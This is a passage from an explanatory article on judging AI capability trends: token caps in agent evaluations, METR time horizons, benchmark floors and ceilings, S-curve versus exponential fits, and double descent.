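Repeated samples give a precise success rate on the questions already in a test, but they don't show how a model would do on others. Hu's eight pattern tasks had only 20 questions each, so even 100,000 attempts per question leave performance on other questions uncertain. On multiple-choice tests, the extra data should be new questions. With four options per question, it takes about 1,900 questions for the gap between a true accuracy of 27% and the 25% expected from guessing to be twice the standard error.

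Testing more model sizes helps most inside the largest gap, such as the one between 13 and 175 billion parameters in the addition example. If a model inside that gap still scores at chance or already scores near the top, the researcher can divide the remaining gap again. Each new size narrows the range where a jump could occur, but a steep smooth curve and a true jump look the same until the tested sizes are close enough together.

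Additional seeds take the most compute because each one is a full training run. If one run in ten succeeds at a given size, three seeds have a 27% chance of including a success, and a researcher needs 29 for a 95% chance. Training 29 seeds is practical for small models but not for the largest ones, where most reported jumps occurred. Until large runs can be repeated with less compute, a jump seen in one large model could be partly luck.

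## Does a flat score mean the model has reached its limit?

A score can stop rising because evaluators cut the model's attempts short. Developers now test many language models as agents, which work on a task in steps, such as running code, reading the output and trying again. To control costs, evaluators cap each attempt at a certain number of tokens, steps or minutes. An attempt that hits the cap usually counts as a failure, even if the model would have solved the task a little later. To count these failures, evaluators have to sweep the token budget.

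McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used existing AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens that a model rereads at each step count toward the cap, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses a million tokens in ten steps.

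Each model made five attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the model's history grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older parts. In the feedback condition, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. In the no-feedback condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, an attempt also ended if the model ran out of tokens or kept submitting essentially the same answer. The cybersecurity tests used only the feedback condition.

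### The cumulative success curve and its edge slope

For each attempt i, McFadyen's team recorded the final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i that the model had used when it first reached that score. On most of the tests, s_i is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. The attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 if t < κ_i

The cumulative success curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. An attempt that produces its first correct answer after 4 million tokens counts as a failure at smaller budgets and as a success at budgets of 4 million or more. One set of long attempts therefore gives a score for every budget up to the cap.

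This shortcut assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, points out that someone with a day to finish a job plans differently from someone with a week, and that the same may be true of agents. The curve also can't fall, because a correct answer keeps its credit even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so it would hide any harm from working longer.

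To judge whether a curve was still rising at the cap, the team calculated its edge slope:

edge slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log10(2), about 0.3, gives the edge slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The team called a curve flat if its edge slope was below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

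One or two late successes can decide whether a curve counts as flat. On a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two are enough to make it count as rising. The FrontierMath sample had 12 tasks, so each model made 60 attempts per condition. A single success between 5 and 10 million tokens adds 1.7 points and gives an edge slope of 5.5, so a model counts as flat on FrontierMath only if none of its 60 attempts first succeeded in that interval. Even that is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a late success, the true edge slope would be 6.6 points, yet 60 independent attempts would record no late success 30% of the time.

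### How much larger budgets added

The table compares scores at a typical published budget with scores at the study's cap. FrontierMath contains very hard math problems with answers a program can check, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro uses real software projects, and HealthBench tests medical advice. The ± figures show the spread across models. The fourth column shows each average gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the cap to the typical budget.

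| Benchmark | Budgets compared, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Attempts that hit the cap, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.2% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.26 ± 0.99 | 9.2 | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
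| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.32 ± 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Evaluations at the usual budgets underestimated what models could do on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Larger budgets helped some models much more than others, and the spread in gains was almost as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew.

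TerminalBench scores were still rising at the cap, although McFadyen and colleagues describe the test as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. The gain of 1.26 points seems negligible, but it came from only a 37% increase in tokens, from 7.3 to 10 million. That increase is 0.137 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the gain is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, which is steeper than the average for Humanity's Last Exam. The edge slopes of all six models were also above the 1-point threshold at the cap.

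The starting point for TerminalBench is also generous. The published time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task, and the team converted the longest one into 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so most tasks usually get far fewer tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the institute's research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million. "Little room for improvement" is therefore a fair description only when each task already gets several million tokens.

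A higher cap can't change the result of an attempt that ended because the model found the answer or kept repeating itself. The share of attempts that hit the cap, shown in the last column of the table, is therefore the most that the average score can rise, provided the agent works in the same way. On TerminalBench that leaves up to 13 points, enough for the 9-point trend to continue for another tenfold increase. On FrontierMath it leaves at most 5, so the average gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase can't continue to 100 million tokens. A small enough share of capped attempts is better evidence of a plateau than a small edge slope, because it also limits the possible gain at budgets that nobody tested. This limit applies only to this agent, and an agent that gave up less easily might do better.

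In the cybersecurity tests, all ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had flattened were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. The team thinks the older model had reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newer one levelled off after completing most of the steps. The slope of their scores at the largest token budget would not be enough to tell these two cases apart.

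### A plateau that held

On HealthBench, all six models' scores flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget 625-fold added only 0.3 points. This is the clearest plateau in the study. An evaluator who had stopped at 16,000 tokens would have correctly concluded that this agent gains little from a larger budget.

Hardly any attempt came near the cap of 10 million tokens. Every attempt without feedback ended because the model was repeating its answer, as did 99.5% of attempts with feedback. After an attempt ends, the cumulative curve keeps its score constant up to the cap. The long flat stretch therefore shows that the models soon stopped producing different answers, not that they worked for millions of tokens without progress.

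AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing whether a break-in succeeds. A model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen's team also mentions missing medical knowledge, unsuitable agent software and limits of the automated grader as possible causes of the flat score.

Separate attempts seemed to help much more than longer ones. The team divided the HealthBench budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them scored at least 0.38, roughly the median. The share of tasks solved rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain may come from errors by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. When stronger models regraded a sample of answers, 17% of GPT-4o-mini's scores turned out to be at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on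 average, but taking the best of ten attempts favors scores that are too high. If errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of the ten scores was inflated by 0.2 or more. The plateau is less vulnerable to this problem, because the curve stayed flat even though additional submissions could only have raised it.

### Why a cap distorts the trend

A token cap can distort comparisons over time because it lowers some models' scores more than others. AISI's July analysis explains why. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, the institute compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. The relation is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so if a task takes a person twice as long, the agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times the tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take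 an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The relation between task length and tokens is rough. AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week-long one billions, but these round figures rise much faster than the fitted exponents imply. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, whereas AISI's figures put the ratio at about a million. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved. Some of these may have needed more tokens than the cap allowed, so the true relation could be steeper than the fitted one.

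A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This matters for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success. Suppose, for example, that every task takes 2 million tokens per hour of human work, and that a laboratory releases three models, each able to handle tasks four times as long as the one before.

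| Release date | Horizon without a cap | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 6 months later | 2 hours | 1.25 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 months later | 8 hours | 1.25 hours | 8 hours |

The horizon doubles every three months without a cap, but with a cap of 2.5 million tokens it appears to double about every nine months and to stop growing in the second half of the year. The cap doesn't affect the oldest model but hides most of what the newest can do, so it lowers the slope of the trend as well as its level. Kaplan's parameter count also distorted a slope by affecting some models more than others. In real tests the cutoff is less sharp because tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens.

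AISI found the same pattern on its short cybersecurity tasks, using the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the most capable models' horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the trend among leading models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated from tests at 2.5 million tokens that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

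The direction of this change is more certain than its size. To estimate a horizon, evaluators need tasks that models fail, and at large budgets they fail few. According to an AISI report quoted by METR, success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate time horizons. The July estimates therefore use a penalized fit, which keeps the curve from taking extreme values when failures are scarce. The 14-hour figure and the steeper trend thus depend partly on the fitting method and on a small number of hard tasks.

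### Newer models make better use of long attempts

Token caps hid less of a model's ability a few years ago. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, notes that earlier agents soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly raised costs. But models released from November 2025 onwards solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens. The study couldn't determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of software.

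One explanation, from Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved with more computation per task only up to the largest amount they had used per task in training. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, especially in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognize. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation because laboratories don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training.

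When McFadyen's team broke down the improvement between model generations, they found that newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in the analysis and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. However, newer models used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. Greater efficiency would make a cap less harmful to newer models, but their ability to complete longer tasks makes it more harmful, and the second effect seems larger so far. A cap that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's. The evaluator should check the cap again for each new model, as METR does in every time-horizon evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

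A cap can also affect models of the same generation differently. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the physical layout of electronic circuits, the same time limit stopped GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The time limit may explain some of the gap between their scores. But token use alone doesn't explain the results, because GLM-5.3, a related model, used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra and scored much lower.

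Readers often can't tell whether a cap on tokens or time affected a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied and found that 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

### The plateau may belong to the agent software

McFadyen used the same simple agent software for every attempt on the five main benchmarks, so the flat curves describe each model combined with that software. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how much the software can matter by testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with different ways of spending the same budget.

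| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reason at length, then answer | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Write several solutions and keep the best | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Write a solution, get feedback, revise | 57.8% | 93.3% |

Writing several solutions works best at 1,000 tokens but then stops improving, while revising with feedback overtakes it and reaches at least 97.8% at 20,000 tokens. Someone who tested only writing several solutions might conclude that the model could solve about 80% of these tasks. Reasoning at length also levels off well below 100%, but dividing its budget differently raises its score to 86.7%. Each task is worth almost 7 points, so only large differences are meaningful.

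A single attempt's score can level off before the model has reached its limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers expected agents to plateau on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, because the models of the time seemed so weak, but no plateau appeared as they added more samples. Single attempts do typically level off over time, but because RE-Bench lets the agent see its score as it works, a simple program could start fresh attempts one after another and keep the best solution. Agents may also stop too soon. On PostTrainBench, where they have ten hours to improve a language model, several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer attempts tended to score higher.

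*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found that after an agent had summarized its history a few times, it improved no faster than independent samples would, and concludes that large budgets favor more parallel sessions. McFadyen's results are more mixed. Splitting the full budget into ten short attempts instead of making one long one raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 6 on TerminalBench, but only 3 on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. Long mathematical work apparently needs long attempts, and a tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish one.

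### Feedback, cost and tasks that gain little

Some of the measured gains depend on help that real users may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure is generous because the score counts any correct submission, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which of a dozen different answers to trust. When only the first or last submission counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change because models kept their correct solutions. Feedback on correctness is realistic for programming, where tests can provide it, and for hacking, where the attacker can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

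The FrontierMath result needs particular caution because it rests on 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. Its average gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

Larger token budgets also cost more money. In the joint study with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt capped at 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. By August 2026, some evaluations of leading models needed hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). Whether a late success is worth paying for depends on the cost per success as well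 as the success rate.

A modest cap is enough for some tasks. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had used until then. The model used the tokens productively, but gained only modestly beyond 5 million. This is compatible with AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. If an agent needs a few million tokens or less to do an hour of human work, the model could have finished most of the tasks it was capable of before using the extra budget. A later model with a horizon of many hours might benefit much more from the same increase.

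METR's curves also show that the slope at the token cap can overstate how much a higher cap would help. Some curves rise just before the cap because the software reminds the model to submit its work when it is about to run out of tokens. A higher cap would move that rise to the new limit without necessarily making it larger. Evaluators should check what happens in the last few steps of an attempt before interpreting a steep slope at the cap as a sign of untapped ability.

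## Has the model stopped improving, or has the test run out of range?

A larger token budget can't raise a score if the model already solves every task in the test. Here the range of task difficulty is truncated. Scores flatten when the tasks are too hard or too easy for the models, even if each new model improves as much as the last.

### Floors and ceilings

Guessing gives a four-option test a floor of about 25%, and its ceiling can be below 100% because some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) mentions both limits and adds that a test can lack tasks of the right difficulty. GPT-2 and even weaker models would all score zero on FrontierMath, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test.

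As an invented example of the effect on a trend, suppose that a model either solves a question or guesses, and that the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions. With each new model, the ratio of questions it solves to questions it guesses on is five times the previous model's.

| Model | Questions it knows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 59.5% |
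| 4 | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 93.5% |

The fourth model gains 23 points and the sixth only 2, although the odds improved by the same factor. The plateau remains when we count failures instead, because the bad answer keys add failures that no model can avoid. Between the last two models, recorded errors fall from 8.7% to 6.5%, while the share of questions beyond the model's ability falls from 3.8% to 0.8%.

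*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, and interprets this as diminishing returns. But a gain of 16.1 points from a score of 44% removes 29% of the wrong answers, and so does a gain of 3.6 points from 87.5%. Returns may well be diminishing, but MMLU scores can't show this when there is so little room left for improvement.

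### From success rates to hours

METR's time horizon replaces the percentage score with a measure that has no fixed maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

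P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These durations are not the time the model itself spends working, which is usually much shorter.

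### Too few tasks beyond the horizon

Evaluators can't estimate a horizon unless the model fails some tasks, as AISI found at large token budgets. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. The estimate becomes imprecise well before that. With β still at 0.6, raising the horizon from 12 to 48 hours raises success on 24-hour tasks from 40% to 60%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted only 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Even if all 19 took 24 hours, the standard error of the success rate could be 11 percentage points, so those tasks alone couldn't reliably distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 48-hour one.

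The confidence intervals widened as models approached the upper end of the task suite's range. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, and the last row comes from Cotra.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
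| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 12.5 |

When there are few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the short ones, because the fitted curve has an assumed shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeds on every task under 15 minutes. This makes its performance strictly better, but its estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

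A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because this removes RE-Bench, where it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at optimization problems in general, so the higher figure isn't clearly wrong.

The *Time Horizon 1.1* update directly tests the effect of a wider range. METR increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, as we would expect if the old suite had too few hard tasks. However, estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which also steepened the trend. METR thinks the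 new tasks came from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the longer range probably explains only part of the change.

The expanded suite soon became too easy as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours.

### Is the trend more reliable than the horizon?

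As with Kaplan's parameter counts, an error that changes every horizon by the same percentage does not change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

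Errors that grow with task length would be more harmful. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the longest estimates are likely to be too long because of noise. If METR also gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short. That bias could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty rises with human time, using data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose roughly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This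 makes the early part of the trend harder to interpret, but it doesn't suggest that recent progress has slowed.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR released revised measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

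The open-ended tasks also extend the test from problems that a program can grade to ones that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is at the floor of the scale, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short, and a later model could improve considerably and still score zero.

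Making the tasks longer works only up to a point. Cotra argues that a month of human work can usually be split into smaller pieces, while an hour spent debugging one program often can't. An agent that can do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects by dividing them up, and the length of the whole project would be a poor measure of its difficulty. METR already excludes the obvious cases, counting 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

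### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Instead of building a longer test, Ho's team combined existing tests that cover different levels of difficulty. They modeled the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

Models that took more than one benchmark let us place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks and one model scores 90% on the easier and 10% on the harder. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the model's capability is 2.2 units above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. A model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark is then 4.4 units behind one that scores 50% on the harder benchmark, even if the two models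 never took the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The capability scale has no natural zero or unit size, so they set both using WinoGrande. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used no release dates, so it did not assume the steady rise over time.

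The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, but several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The formula also runs from 0% to 100%, so a test with a higher floor or a lower ceiling can distort the estimates. With α at 1, a model that guesses on a four-option test appears only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty, however weak it is. Because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

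Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. On Ho's scale, the assumed S-shape determines the distances, and another shape could stretch one part of the scale while keeping nearly the same ranking. This matters for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of Ho's scale, and estimated that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

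Converting the scale into hours also assumes that the relation between the two holds for models METR hasn't measured. Ho's team found a close relation between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon (R² = 0.85), but only for models that METR had measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons converted from the index with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much of the error comes from extending the conversion and how much from the change in tasks.

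### An S-curve already past its midpoint?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a slowdown as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

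Ge and colleagues judged the fits by squared error in the horizon itself, and the S-curve's error was 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. This measure gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds 299 to the total squared error, whereas estimating GPT-4's horizon at a tenth of its actual 5.4 minutes adds only 24. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them.

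METR objects that data from the early part of an S-curve can't determine where it will level off. For example, two logistic curves can start at 1 with the same initial growth rate but level off at 100 and 1,000.

| Pure exponential growth | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three doublings of the exponential, the curves differ by 6%, far less than the uncertainty in any of METR's horizons. If we know the growth rate exactly, we can calculate the ceiling from a measurement y, taken when the exponential has reached 8, as 7y/(8 − y). A measurement of 7.90 gives a ceiling of 553, and one of 7.98, just 1% higher, gives almost 2,800. In practice, researchers must estimate the growth rate from the same data, which makes the ceiling even less certain.

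Ge's curve avoids this problem only if the data extend past its midpoint, and results from the next leading model suggest that they don't. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, which fell between the releases of o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, with one of 138 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be about three to five hours, or four to seven using METR's revised estimates for both models. METR added Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, 11 days after the date on Ge's preprint. That estimate is well above both ranges, but its interval extends down to 5.3 hours, so a ceiling near the top of the revised range remains possible.

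Ge's team also proposed a second model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for basic capabilities and one for reasoning. It stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026 and then levels off. Extending that doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 6.4 hours in July. The reasoning curve passes its midpoint in June, so it can only about double after that, which puts the plateau at roughly 13 hours. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that in February, about five months before growth was supposed to level off. Newsroom America reports that METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities in November. That counts against a plateau, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

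The seven-month exponential was also too low. It predicts about 4 hours for February, a third of Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. Part of the gap may come from METR's larger suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by half. But growth had also sped up, and forecasters struggled to judge by how much. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

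These results are evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but a much higher ceiling is still possible. Logistic growth is slower than exponential growth by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a horizon of 12 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours would have slowed growth by 12% and a ceiling of 1,000 hours by about 1%, too little to detect when the horizon estimates are this uncertain.

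## When does a trend reverse beyond the tested range?

Some trends reverse beyond the tested range. If a sweep covers only one side of the reversal, anyone who extrapolates past it will get the trend's direction wrong, whereas missing a ceiling only means misjudging how far the trend will go. A team might therefore reject larger models that would have done better, or keep training after more training has started to make the model worse.

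### Double descent

In classical statistics, a model that is too small misses patterns in its training data, and one that is too large also fits the noise, so the error on new data forms a U as models grow. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin et al., 2018) found that this U is only the left part of a longer curve. The error peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, and then fell again in larger models, typically to below the bottom of the U.

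In one experiment, researchers trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of fixed random features in each model. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model couldn't classify new digits at all. For an ordinary neural network trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the corresponding threshold was 40,000 parameters (the number of images times the number of classes), which required only about 50 hidden units.

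Linear regression has a similar peak, which we can calculate. With n training examples and p random Gaussian features, noise in the training data adds this much to the average squared error on new data, as a multiple of the noise variance:

p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

The second formula assumes that we choose the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. With 100 examples, the formulas give:

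| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

At the threshold, only one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients must take extreme values to match the noise. With more features, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest coefficients gives a smoother curve. Someone who stopped at 98 features would conclude that larger models perform much worse, while someone who tried only 50, 200 and 800 would miss the peak. Belkin and colleagues suggested that such gaps were one reason researchers had overlooked the peak in neural networks, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) agrees that finding it can require closely spaced model sizes. A few researchers had already seen it, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to work from about three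 decades earlier.

The same peak can appear during a single training run. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. The paper reported a peak where this number matches the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large image classifier's error on new data can fall, rise and fall again. More data moves the peak towards larger models, and some translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The peak was strongest when some training labels were wrong, and it mostly disappeared when the team stopped each run at its best point.

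Double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, such as Kaplan's and Hoffmann's, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). One likely reason is that these models are far too small, relative to their training data, to reach the threshold. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model has far more training tokens than parameters and sees most tokens only once. Models trained on a small text hundreds of times, like those in the comparison with diffusion, could come much closer to the threshold.

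### Tasks on which larger models did worse

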